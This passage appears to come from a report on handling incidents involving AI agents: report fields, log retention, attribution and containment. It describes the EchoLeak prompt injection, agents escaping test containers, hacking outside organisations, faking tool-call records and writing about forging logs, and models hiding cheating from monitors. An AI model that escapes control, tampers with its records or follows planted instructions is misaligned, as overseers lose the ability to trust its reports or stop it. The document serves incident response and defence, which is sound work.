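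All of these harm codings are based on Microsoft's finding of no known exploitation. The finding is plausible, but its strength depends on which logs Microsoft searched and how far back those logs went. A report form should therefore include a field for the evidence behind a "no harm" answer.

### Schemes for the report itself

A report form sets the questions for reporters, and taxonomies supply the answers. Perset and colleagues' 29 criteria for the OECD are one set of questions. CSET's researchers proposed components for mandatory reports of incidents and near misses: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. Sidhu and colleagues compared these with the European Commission's forms and wrote their own template.

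| Subject | OECD criteria | CSET components | 2026 template |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Context of use, autonomy, interaction between systems | Technical documents, such as model cards and datasheets | Model name and version, intended and actual use; autonomy and tools in free text |
| The cause | Direct or contributing; misuse, overreliance or human error; data, model or system failure | Detailed categories from the first report | Suspected factors only, as tick boxes and text |
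| The harm | Type, severity and affected groups, such as children or businesses | Type and severity, plus frequency, whether it can be remedied and whether people could opt out | Type, affected parties, numbers of users and non-users, economic damage |

The main disagreement is about when to ask for causes. Reporters who must give a full causal analysis immediately will guess, because the investigation has barely begun. Sidhu and colleagues' template allows for this by having reporters label each submission as initial, follow-up or final, mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and describe what the system did without explaining why.

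Filling in their template for EchoLeak shows some gaps. Its tick boxes for harm include "privacy violation" but have no option for harm that could have happened but did not, so a reporter would have to overstate the harm or choose "other". The choices for intended use include facial recognition and medical diagnosis but not an agent or office assistant. The agent's tools and autonomy determined how much data an attacker could reach, but the reporter has to describe them in an open text box, where answers are hard to count.

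Agent-specific proposals would fill these gaps but make the form longer. Ezell and colleagues want each report to identify the tools, their versions and what they allow the agent to do. Pustozerova and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts, add changes to the agent's memory, messages between agents, the identity behind each tool call, and the difference between what the agent was designed to do alone and what it did alone. They do not specify which fields should be mandatory. Practitioners who saw an early version of Bieringer and colleagues' security taxonomy had already complained that it was bureaucratic and that it required facts the reporter would not know.

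### Overlap and disagreement

Incidents seldom fit one category. Reddy and Gujral mapped the steps of the EchoLeak vulnerability to a list of ten risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit software-security group, and found that it touched at least five. Kumar and colleagues also found overlap when they applied OWASP's newer list for agents, with 451 records receiving 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each. This overlap is harmless in a search for similar cases, but it becomes a problem if a regulator adds up the categories and reads the total as a number of incidents, or ranks risks by how often a code appears.

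Some boundaries are also hard to judge. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 of their 487 records as debatable on whether the agent acted, was the target, or merely advised a person who acted. Among records in which the agent acted, 33% involved realised harm, but that figure could be anywhere from 27% to 42%, depending on how the debatable cases were resolved. Publishing this range is sensible because it shows readers how much the figure depends on the coders' judgement.

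Whether two people would choose the same codes is a separate question, and few AI incident schemes come with a test of it. Kumar and colleagues have no agreement statistic, because their second reviewer could see the first one's labels. Where researchers did measure agreement, they used one of two statistics. The Jaccard index divides the labels two coders share by all the labels either of them used. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

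κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90% of yes-or-no labels but would have agreed on 80% by chance, kappa is only 0.5, where 1 means complete agreement.

| Work | What people coded | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Bieringer and colleagues | 5 AI security incidents, with open-ended labels | Jaccard 0.65–0.78, mean 0.71 |
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | Responses to AI incidents, in 32 subcategories | Kappa 0.76; Jaccard 0.66 |
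| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | 31 service failures, in 4 cause categories | Kappa 0.89 |

Bieringer and colleagues' three coders disagreed most about harm, where two of them had much less background than the third. Legal thresholds that depend on harm may therefore be applied inconsistently, although five incidents are too few for a firm estimate. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), the average agreement combines very different results across categories, including a kappa of just 0.17 for measures that protect against conflicts of interest. Agreement was highest in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), whose raters first tried their draft rules on about a fifth of 156 incidents, settled their disagreements and rewrote the rulebook. They also had only four categories to choose from. This suggests that raters will agree more with a short list of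 categories and tested instructions than with a long list, but the service failures may simply have been easier to classify.

The evidence on using language models as coders is mixed. Bieringer and colleagues measured agreement of about 0.55 between ChatGPT and their human coders, well below the agreement among the humans. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the language model agreed with each annotator more closely (kappa 0.84 and 0.88) than the two annotators agreed with each other. This later test may have used a better model, and it covered only labelling responses that had already been extracted from the source. A language model could plausibly propose codes for a person to check, particularly if the rulebook is clear.

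Experts can also agree on the facts but disagree about severity. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). Both agreed that an attacker could reach the system over a network without special access or any action by the user, so they presumably disagreed about how far the consequences would go. A company that escalates only critical vulnerabilities would have escalated EchoLeak based on Microsoft's score but not on the database's.

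High agreement between coders does not make a coding correct, because coders who read the same news story will all miss whatever it omits. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty about cause, harm and severity is unavoidable. The gaps are severe for agents. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, public sources don't show whether safeguards worked in 390 of the 487 entries, and the agent's level of access to its tools is unknown in all 487. Only the companies that hold the records can supply this information, so better categories will not fill the gaps.

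### Categories that age, and text that doesn't fit

Categories tied to a technology go out of date with it. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a scheme based on the methods used before transformers, the design behind current language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising categories can also distort trends. A database that adopted Microsoft's taxonomy in 2025 would have no cases recorded as goal hijacking before the June 2026 revision, so a chart of its totals would make the problem appear to start then.

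Kumar and colleagues keep the record of each event separate from its codes. Each record has a permanent number and a supporting quotation, and the OWASP codes carry a version, so coders can reclassify old records when a new edition appears. This is better than freezing the categories, which would preserve the trend but make it steadily less relevant. Reclassifying works only if the record describes the event in enough detail.

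Ezell and colleagues relay another argument for free text from the editors of the AI Incident Database. The editors' example is two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misread stop sign. Someone classifying them with few details could give both the same codes for harm and technical cause. A one-sentence description would preserve the difference.

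Pustozerova and colleagues prefer categories to narrative in standardised reports, to protect privacy. Free text can expose personal data or trade secrets, and an attacker might provoke an incident so that a rival's confidential details are disclosed in the report. Categories carry some of the same risk, since a rare combination can identify a company even without naming it. They suggest giving different readers different levels of detail, which seems the best compromise. The authority would receive a short narrative, and the public would receive categories broad enough that each covers several reports.

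### What can differ and what cannot

Sidhu and colleagues argue that the field does not need a single taxonomy, because causal, failure-mode and harm schemes serve different purposes and a repository can use several at once. EchoLeak, for example, can be accurately labelled a "scaffolding failure", a "prompt injection" and a "possible loss of privacy", and each label is useful to someone. The AI Incident Database already hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT schemes side by side, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database, so totals from different schemes may cover different incidents.

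Legal definitions differ from other definitions because they create duties. EchoLeak is a hazard under the OECD's definitions, a security incident under US federal guidance, and outside the EU's duty to report serious incidents. A company cannot satisfy all three authorities with one answer unless the authorities agree on the terms or accept the same underlying facts. Databases are no better a guide to what counts as an AI incident. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that one repository included smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre.

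Sidhu and colleagues' reply therefore holds as long as no law bases a duty on a descriptive category. If a statute requires companies to report "goal hijacking", for example, it needs to define that term as carefully as any other legal term.

### The smallest useful set of fields

A first report can be short if it contains the facts others need to work out the codes later. Nine fields seem to be enough for responders, authorities and statisticians. They exclude detailed causes, which can wait for a follow-up report, and the number of successful runs or transactions, which a company could report periodically instead of after each incident.

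An identifier and links to related reports prevent double counting. Kumar and colleagues had to merge 115 duplicates out of 602 candidate records. Bieringer and colleagues' scheme includes the links, and Sidhu and colleagues' template includes the identifier. The template also includes a contact for follow-up, which responders need first, and dates marked as known, estimated or unknown, which an authority needs to check a deadline.

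There is wide support for naming the exact system and version. Ezell, Bieringer and Sidhu, each with colleagues, include it, and Agarwal and Nene criticise existing databases for leaving it out. Sidhu and colleagues want the account of events to describe observable behaviour without causal explanation, while Pustozerova and colleagues stress the sequence of steps. Pustozerova and colleagues also support a field for the tools and permissions the agent used, as do Ezell and colleagues.

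Recording the source of the instruction separates attacks, misuse and actions the agent took without instruction. This field draws on Pustozerova and colleagues' record of who delegated the task and on Kumar and colleagues' categories for what triggered the event. The OECD, CSET and Sidhu and colleagues all record the type of harm and who suffered it. The distinction between actual and possible harm comes from CSET and from Kumar and colleagues. Bieringer and colleagues' work supports the last field, on safeguards. Responders would add whether the agent is still running.

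The table applies the nine fields to EchoLeak, using public information.

| Field | Main use | Entry for EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier and related reports | Counting | CVE-2025-32711; no linked incidents known |
| Reporter and contact | Response | Aim Security, reporting to Microsoft |
| Start, detection and end, with time zone and certainty | Notification | Start unknown; found January 2025; fixed May 2025 |
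| System and exact version | Response, counting | Microsoft 365 Copilot; model version unknown |
| What happened, in order | All three | Copilot read a planted email and put internal data into an outgoing image address |
| Tools and permissions used | Response | Read access to the user's email and files |
| Source of the instruction | Notification, counting | An outside attacker; in this case, researchers |
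| Harm: actual, possible or none; type; who; basis | Notification, counting | Possible loss of confidential data; no known victims; extent of Microsoft's search unknown |
| Safeguards that failed or held, and current status | Response | Input filter, link filter and browser restrictions all failed; Microsoft has fixed the fault |

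## The records an investigator needs

The entry for EchoLeak leaves several facts uncertain, including the version of the model and the extent of Microsoft's search for victims. Only organisations that kept records while the agent was running can supply missing facts like these. Investigators need fuller records for agents than for chatbots, because they have to explain the whole sequence of what the agent read, decided and did.

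### Why investigators often cannot reconstruct the path

An engineer investigating a chatbot's bad answer can often ask the same question again, but repeating an agent's run is much harder. Suppose the purchasing agent that sent €40,000 to the wrong account had read an invoice, the supplier's website and its own notes from earlier jobs. A week later, the website may have changed and the agent may have overwritten its notes. Even with identical inputs, the agent may act differently because a language model's output is usually partly random.

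Pustozerova and colleagues add that planted text may exist only briefly in an agent's context, which is all the text the model can process at once. Agents also combine tools and other agents as they work, so the combination that led to an incident may never have been tested.

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much evidence investigators can lack even when a developer cooperates. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they had about 1,300 unredacted transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not recover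 the action times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them instead and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Most transcripts also lacked some of the agent's activity, partly because resetting the containers (the isolated environments where the agents ran) had wiped recent entries. METR estimates that it still had a little over 90% of the agents' message board activity. That was enough to establish the main events, but a smaller company with less thorough logging would probably recover much less.

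### What to report and what to retain

Ezell and colleagues sort the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information. For each, they separate what an incident report should include from what the developer or deployer should keep and give investigators on request.

| Class | In the report | Retained for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts, such as tool outputs that reveal nothing about a user | All inputs and outputs of the model and the other components, including reasoning text, with times, locations and anonymised user and session identifiers |
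| System documentation and access | Links to published documents; exact model and system version; non-sensitive settings, such as how random the output was | Training methods and data, test results, safeguards and change logs; if needed, the scaffolding code and access to the same model version |
| Tool information | Each tool's name, version and functions; the services it reaches; access requirements; instructions; the user data it collects | Each call and response, how the agent gained access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use |

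Separate logs for each component help investigators locate a fault. If a purchasing agent's model wrote the correct account number but the bank received a different one, the error arose in the software between them. Investigators who had only the model's log would see no error.

Investigators also need change logs that cover every recent change. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, although each had looked beneficial alone. An investigator who saw only the last change might have judged it harmless and ended the investigation.

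Tool information covers facts that never pass through the model. For example, a log of browser screenshots may not show that the user accepted a data-sharing policy in an earlier session. An agent may also buy the wrong goods because the shopping basket already contained something when the agent started. Users hold some of this information, such as the permissions they granted, so developers may have to ask them for it.

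For severe incidents, investigators may need to examine the model itself. Ezell and colleagues suggest doing this on the developer's premises or through a purpose-built interface.

### What security incidents require as well

When an attacker may be involved, investigators need to know where the attacker got in and whose authority the agent was using. Pustozerova and colleagues list 17 elements to record. Many match the classes above, such as message histories, reasoning text and the exact tools the agent called. The table shows how the main additions apply to the missing €40,000.

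| Record | What it contains | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Memory reads and writes | The data the agent read and every change it made | A false account number entered the agent's memory weeks earlier |
| Designed and exercised autonomy | What the agent was allowed to do alone, and what it did alone | The agent paid without the approval its designers intended |
| Delegation chain | Each person or agent that passed on the task | The request began with a supplier's agent, not the finance department |
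| Identity used for each tool call | The account and permissions behind the action | The agent paid through an administrator's account |
| Messages between agents | Everything the agents sent one another | A checking agent relied on another agent's false statement that a manager had approved |

An investigator needs a full copy of any memory the agent can write to, because an attacker may have altered it a little at a time. A version number is enough for reference data the agent cannot change.

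The 17 elements include three pairs that record both the design and what happened: the autonomy allowed and used, the tools available and used, and the planned and actual arrangement of agents. With both halves, an investigator can distinguish an agent that exceeded its limits from one whose limits were too loose. Recording the identity behind a tool call helps in the same way. If the agent legitimately had an administrator's permissions, the company should narrow them, but if it got them by bypassing an access control, the company has a more serious problem.

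Raw records can still be hard to interpret. A browser agent's log may show where on a page the agent clicked, but not that the click pressed "approve". Recording the button's label at the time helps, since the page may look different later. Clocks on separate machines may also be out of sync, which can put events in the wrong order.

Authentication tokens, one of the 17 elements, need care because they work like temporary passwords, and anyone who reads a log containing them may be able to use them. Recording a reference number for each token instead would usually preserve the audit trail without that risk.

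### How long the records last

The EU's AI Act requires the systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that these articles don't require fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A company could therefore keep its logs for the full period and still be unable to explain what its agent did.

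The minimum also applies only to high-risk systems. Amendments have postponed the requirements for these systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety law. An ordinary purchasing agent would probably not be high-risk.

Developers' own retention periods can be much shorter. Ezell and colleagues report that in May 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which the developer stores nothing unless the law requires it.

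The detection delays of 2026 suggest that 30 days is too short a time to keep records. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false Philadelphia tip, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, both in records of their own tests. If customers' agents had done the same things, the developer would have deleted its copy under a 30-day rule before anyone looked for it.

Even six months is sometimes too short a time to keep logs. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence of agents getting around access restrictions as early as 6 March. The paper was published 201 days later, 17 days after a log kept for six months from that date could have expired.

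Zero retention is useful where, for example, a hospital does not want a supplier to hold patients' details. Investigators can still have evidence if the deployer keeps its own log, but each company may assume the other is keeping one. The deployer's log may also lack the model's full reasoning text. A sensible contract would specify which party keeps which records, and for how long.

Ezell and colleagues propose keeping records for a limited default period, which developers extend when an incident needs investigation, with longer periods for agents that handle money or use people's accounts. This seems better than a single period for all agents because it keeps the most data where the potential harm is greatest, but it still depends on companies' choices. In September 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, recommended in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting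 Regimes* that governments specify what data frontier developers must preserve.

### Tracing an action to an agent and its operator

An outside victim first has to work out that an agent was involved. *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) describes some clues, such as code with long explanatory comments. In one ransomware attack, the recovered code included an explanation of why the agent had prioritized certain databases. Human attackers rarely document their intentions so thoroughly, but they could easily add or remove such comments to mislead investigators.

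Knowing that an AI agent carried out an attack, or even which model it ran on, does not tell an investigator who operated it. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. The model is often unknown too. By 17 November 2026, the database *AI Hacking Incidents* had collected 289 reported attacks in which the attackers had used AI or probably had, and the reports named the model in 119 of them.

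The victim's best starting point is its own server logs, which usually show the time of each request, the network address it came from and any account involved. The address may lead to a cloud company, but Chan, Wei and colleagues warn in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that addresses change and several users may share one. Login tokens can identify an account at a single service but cannot connect an agent's actions across services or link an agent to others it has created.

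Agents can also use somebody else's equipment. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents reached the internet through a computing environment that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. The agents could control this environment because someone had hacked it. Its internet address would have pointed to the customer, who was also a victim.

At that point the victim needs help from the cloud company or the developer, which can compare the victim's times and requests with its own records. Missing times for individual actions make this comparison much harder. OpenAI and Hugging Face eventually made the connection by comparing what each knew about the stolen credentials.

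Outsiders can sometimes make progress on an investigation without the developer's help. Cable and colleagues studied urlquery.net, a security service that opens web addresses for its users and publishes many of the results. Agents had used it to reach pages they could not open directly. The researchers found tens of thousands of queries that appeared to come from agents, and three attempts to hack public data providers. They linked two of those attempts to agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged, because their targets, tactics and timing matched. This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than a match with OpenAI's own logs would be.

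Public records also leave the extent of the damage uncertain. Cable and colleagues saw no successful attack but could not examine private scans. For *Rogue Agents Investigation* (2026), Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues spent 48 hours on public data about related activity and found that the agents had entered some staging environments, where organisations test software before release. Some of the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible, so the investigators could not rule out access to sensitive data. An administrator had also deleted an agent's message from a wiki, and it survived only because someone else had saved a copy. Anyone cleaning up after an agent should first copy what it left behind.

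### How far agent identifiers have come

Chan and colleagues propose giving each running agent a unique identifier, protected by cryptography against forgery. The identifier could link an agent to any helpers it creates and carry information about its tools and safeguards. A separate process, identity binding, would connect the agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. A trusted intermediary could keep that name private and release it when the law allows, much as police can trace a car's owner from its number plate.

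In 2025 much of this was still a proposal, and basic questions remained open about where to require identifiers and who could ask for the name linked to one. GovAI's September 2026 brief still recommends that governments require more reliable attribution.

Identifiers would probably work best for agents that make honest mistakes. The police could have learned from an identifier on the Philadelphia tip that software had sent it, and whom to call. An agent that is evading restrictions has no reason to present an identifier, and it may lose the one it has by working through another company's machine. Websites could refuse unidentified agents, but they would first have to distinguish them from people and ordinary software.

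Identifiers also create risks. Leaked records of the sites an agent visits could expose its user's habits and help attackers plant instructions on those sites. Chan and colleagues also worry about the effect of reduced anonymity on whistleblowers. Requiring identifiers only for payments and official forms, where people usually already have to identify themselves, would avoid much of this problem.

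### Privacy, secrets and the cost of keeping everything

Full logs contain other people's messages, files and account details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, which conflicts with keeping everything in case it becomes useful. Logs can also reveal a developer's methods. These concerns justify short default retention periods and strict access controls, but they apply less strongly to the records of a known incident, which are kept for a specific purpose.

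Storing transcripts for one investigation costs less than storing routine logs of every run. Many of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. If all 1,300 transcripts averaged ten million tokens of about four characters each, they would take up about 52 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A billion runs of that length would need 40 million gigabytes. Most runs are presumably far shorter, but a developer with a billion of them still has good reason to delete routine logs.

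Reading the logs can cost more than storing them. METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI to analyse the records with AI agents. Those agents missed a large amount of data in one early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also could not rule out deliberate deception, because the model doing the analysis had taken part in the attack. If logs had structured fields for the time, tool and identity behind each action, people could find the important passages with an ordinary search and read them themselves.

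### When the record is misleading

Training can make a model's reasoning text an even less reliable guide to its behaviour. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide the cheating. Investigators therefore need to know whether the developer used the reasoning text in training, which is another reason to preserve training documentation.

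An agent's written reasoning is still worth keeping. In the Hugging Face incident, agents wrote openly about forging the record of their actions, apparently because they assumed the automated scorer would not read their reasoning. Investigators can treat such passages as leads and check them against tool calls and logs from outside servers.

The tool calls in a transcript can be false too. Some of the agents broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carried out commands, so they could appear to run one command while running another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the result was "SPOOFTEST". METR found faked calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were obvious small-scale tests, but METR could not rule out subtler alterations.

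Tamper-evident storage is a partial answer. A common method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The software computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ + entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function, hₙ is the fingerprint of entry number n, and the plus sign means joining two pieces of text. If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do those of the entries after it. An intruder could recompute them all, so the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party that the intruder cannot reach. If the chain uses a fingerprint of each entry in place of its text, the company can delete personal data to comply with privacy rules without breaking the chain.

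A hash chain proves only that nobody has changed an entry since the software recorded it. If an agent fakes a tool call before it reaches the log, the chain preserves the fake. A second record, made on a machine the agent cannot control, is therefore at least as important. For example, a network gateway's log might show that an agent contacted Hugging Face while its transcript showed a harmless command. Pustozerova and colleagues want tamper-resistant records of context and memory, but they consider storing so much data efficiently an open research problem.

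### Who should see what

Most objections about privacy and trade secrets concern disclosure more than storage, and a company can keep a complete log while disclosing only parts of it. Authorities and the public can usually rely on the incident report. Investigators may need the whole log, under controlled conditions. Affected organisations need the parts of the log that show what the agent did to their systems, including times, addresses, files and credentials, but they don't need to know how the developer trained the model.

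The Hugging Face investigation used a version of this arrangement. The investigators had access to the unredacted transcripts, and their private report to OpenAI included more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. The weakness is that OpenAI decided what the public could see. METR also acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its drafting decisions.

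Publishing only totals would protect companies better, but Pustozerova and colleagues describe a way around that protection. Suppose an authority publishes a category only once it contains ten reports. A competitor could file nine false reports, and if the category then appeared, the competitor would know that somebody else had reported a real incident of that kind. Checking who files each report would make this harder, as would adding small random errors to the published totals.

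## Containing an incident and recovering from it

An agent may still be making payments or copying files while staff collect its records. Somebody has to decide whether to stop it, what else to switch off, and when it can safely run again.

In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents involving AI agents, after a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the US government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing these environments. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) identifies unreleased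 models and models with reduced safeguards as a particular concern. The practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents, and NSA (2026) urges every organisation that uses AI to adopt them.

The guidance groups the practices into five stages. The last three columns of the table show how each stage would typically work in a company.

| Stage | Key practices | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out |
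|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. readiness of the organisation and its staff | Lists of agents, accounts and tools | Executives, system owners, security staff | Limited permissions, a shutdown policy, trained responders |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. validate and secure the monitors | Alerts, complaints, outside reports | On-call staff | An incident with a severity level, or a recorded reason for dismissing the alert |
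| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence; 6. mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Logs, memory, lists of running agents and live credentials | The incident commander, who leads the response | A contained agent and an intact record |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Findings on the cause, test results | Executives | A decision to restart, restrict or retire the agent |
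| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. notify government; 10. share information publicly | Confirmed and provisional facts | Legal and communications staff | Notices and later corrections |

### How agents change ordinary cyber response

The ten practices build on NIST's general advice on cybersecurity incidents, set out by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. Much of that advice still works for agents. At NIST's workshop in May 2026, Robert Saul, who runs a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued that responders need the same planning cycle, applied to new assets and new kinds of failure. According to NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity agreed that the cycle still applies but thought agents expose a weakness in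 every phase.

A security team normally looks for an intruder, removes them and closes the route they used. But an agent incident may have no intruder, as when the purchasing agent sends €40,000 to the wrong account through its own mistake. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, noted cases without an attacker in a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents (In-Q-Tel, 2026).

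The agent's actions may also look normal, because it used permissions the company had given it. Disconnecting a computer from the network is a common way to contain an intruder, but it does little if the agent runs on a supplier's servers and reaches the bank through a valid account. Lambros therefore wants responders to contain an agent by restricting its permissions.

Stopping the main agent may not end the incident, since the agent may have created sub-agents, scheduled a later job or passed its login token to another program. Errors in its stored memory can also cause harm after a restart. If the agent wrote the wrong account number in its notes, a restarted copy will read them and pay the wrong account again. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), includes separate playbooks (step-by-step instructions) for two attacks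 that plant false material in an agent's memory. An agent can also corrupt its memory without an attack, so its memory is worth checking after an ordinary malfunction too.

Sometimes an agent starts to fail because a supplier changed the model or a deployer edited the agent's instructions, even though its permissions stayed the same. The response team then needs the engineers who know what changed. Saul warned that these engineers may never have taken part in an incident response.

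NIST published its findings from the workshop as IR 8621 on 2 November. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It also describes gaps in how organisations prepare and respond. The main areas NIST lists for future work include updating its general incident guidance and creating resources to help model developers prepare. Until those appear, a business that uses agents has to combine general cybersecurity advice with guidance aimed mostly at AI laboratories.

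### Preparing to stop an agent

NIST, NSA and CISA advise giving each agent only the access its task requires. Where possible, an agent should connect only to network addresses on a strict list, through a gateway that the operator monitors. The agencies also recommend single-use computing environments, which make it harder for an agent to leave messages for its next run. Operators should look for ways an agent could keep running after a shutdown, such as copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or running a model where nobody monitors it.

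The agencies also want clear instructions about a task's limits, but network restrictions are more dependable because instructions can be wrong. In the hacking exercise whose fictional target shared a real company's name, restricting network access to the fictional company's servers would probably have kept Google's Gemini away from the real company's. Under the guidance, operators should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Johnson reports that experts think the test environments of summer 2026 lacked both adequate technical controls and outside monitoring tools.

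Saul (2026) gives a shorter list that any company could use. Staff catalogue the accounts and keys that a system uses, map where its data goes, describe how it fails, and draw up one decision tree for containment. The tree covers what they can isolate without breaking the business and what harm doing nothing would cause. Cataloguing is probably the best first step, because staff can't revoke a credential they don't know about.

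Organizations also need to decide before an incident who can act. The federal guidance calls for policies on when to take a model or test offline, and for infrastructure that can enforce the planned response automatically. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* (December 2026) makes a similar argument about criminals who use automated tools. It cites a security firm's finding that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. A response that waits for the usual approvals may therefore come too late, so the FBI wants people to choose in advance which protections run automatically and which decisions stay with the service's owner. The guide isn't about a company's own agents, but its reasoning also applies to an agent that acts in seconds, because there is just as little time for approvals.

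The FBI also suggests trying out each protection and then repeating an everyday task, such as a customer paying a bill, to see whether the service still works. This test takes little effort and would suit agents well. Staff who know that withdrawing an agent's credentials won't stop the payroll will hesitate less to do so when an alert arrives at night.

Plans often fail because nobody has practised them. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks companies whether they have rehearsed for two or more severe incidents in the same week. Incidents could coincide if one faulty model update affects several of a company's agents at once.

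### Detecting an incident and setting its severity

On-call staff receive alerts and complaints and decide whether to declare an incident. They may dismiss a real incident, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June, or never receive an alert because the monitor failed. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because people cannot read so much data. Johnson reports that the federal guidance cautions against relying on AI alone. A monitoring model may share a weakness with the agent it monitors, such as susceptibility to the same planted text, that a simple rule at the network gateway would not have.

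Staff also need to know what counts as a control incident. In its announcement, NSA describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, so staff who read only the announcement might overlook the purely internal incidents that the guidance also covers.

Once staff recognise an incident, they use a severity scale to decide how fast to act. NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to define severity scores for control incidents and near misses, but leave work on the scores for the future. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* has a usable four-level scale. The last column of the table applies it to the purchasing agent.

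| Level | Microsoft's definition | Respond within | Microsoft's examples | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0, critical | The agent has harmed people or systems, or is doing so | 1 hour | Unauthorised payments, a leak of personal data | €40,000 reaches the wrong account |
| P1, high | The agent bypassed a policy and could cause harm if nobody acts | 4 hours | A successful prompt injection, a kill switch that fails | The agent skips approval, but the bank stops the payment |
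| P2, medium | Unusual behaviour with no confirmed harm | 24 hours | Unexpected tool calls, gaps in the audit log | The agent looks up accounts unrelated to its task |
| P3, low | A configuration fault that affects no users | 1 week | A badly written policy rule | The agent has unlimited authority but has paid everyone correctly |

Microsoft allows 15 minutes to choose a level and a category and to appoint an incident commander. For a P0 incident, staff stop the agent, cut it off from all networks, preserve the logs and tell the legal team within an hour. For P1, they disable the tool or rule involved and, if possible, restrict the agent to read-only access. The instructions are inconsistent, because the accompanying flowchart prescribes the kill switch for P1 as well. A company adopting the scale should decide which P1 response to use before an incident occurs.

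The bigger weakness is that the level depends heavily on harm staff have already confirmed. The unusual network activity that OpenAI's security tool flagged on 27 June would probably have counted as P2, with a day to respond, although the agents involved were skilled at hacking and had reduced safeguards. Staff have four hours to respond to a failed kill switch, even if the agent can still make payments. CoSAI would also have staff consider an incident's "blast radius", meaning how much it could affect. A sensible amendment to Microsoft's scale would raise the level by one whenever an agent is still running and can reach money, personal data or outside systems.

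The workflow's legal notes need checking before anyone relies on them. They cite Article 62 of the EU's AI Act for reporting serious incidents, but the adopted law puts that duty in Article 73.

### Choosing what to shut down

CoSAI's sample responsibility chart makes the incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, and the engineers carry out both. The commander consults the legal team before taking the model offline and informs the communications staff. Consulting lawyers is reasonable on a weekday afternoon, but at night it could delay the shutdown by an hour. It would be better for the lawyers to agree in advance on the conditions for taking a model offline, so that the commander only has to tell them afterwards.

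CoSAI's measures include switching to a known safe copy of the model, which requires control over it. Most deployers rent a model from a developer and cannot alter or retrain it, but they still have several options.

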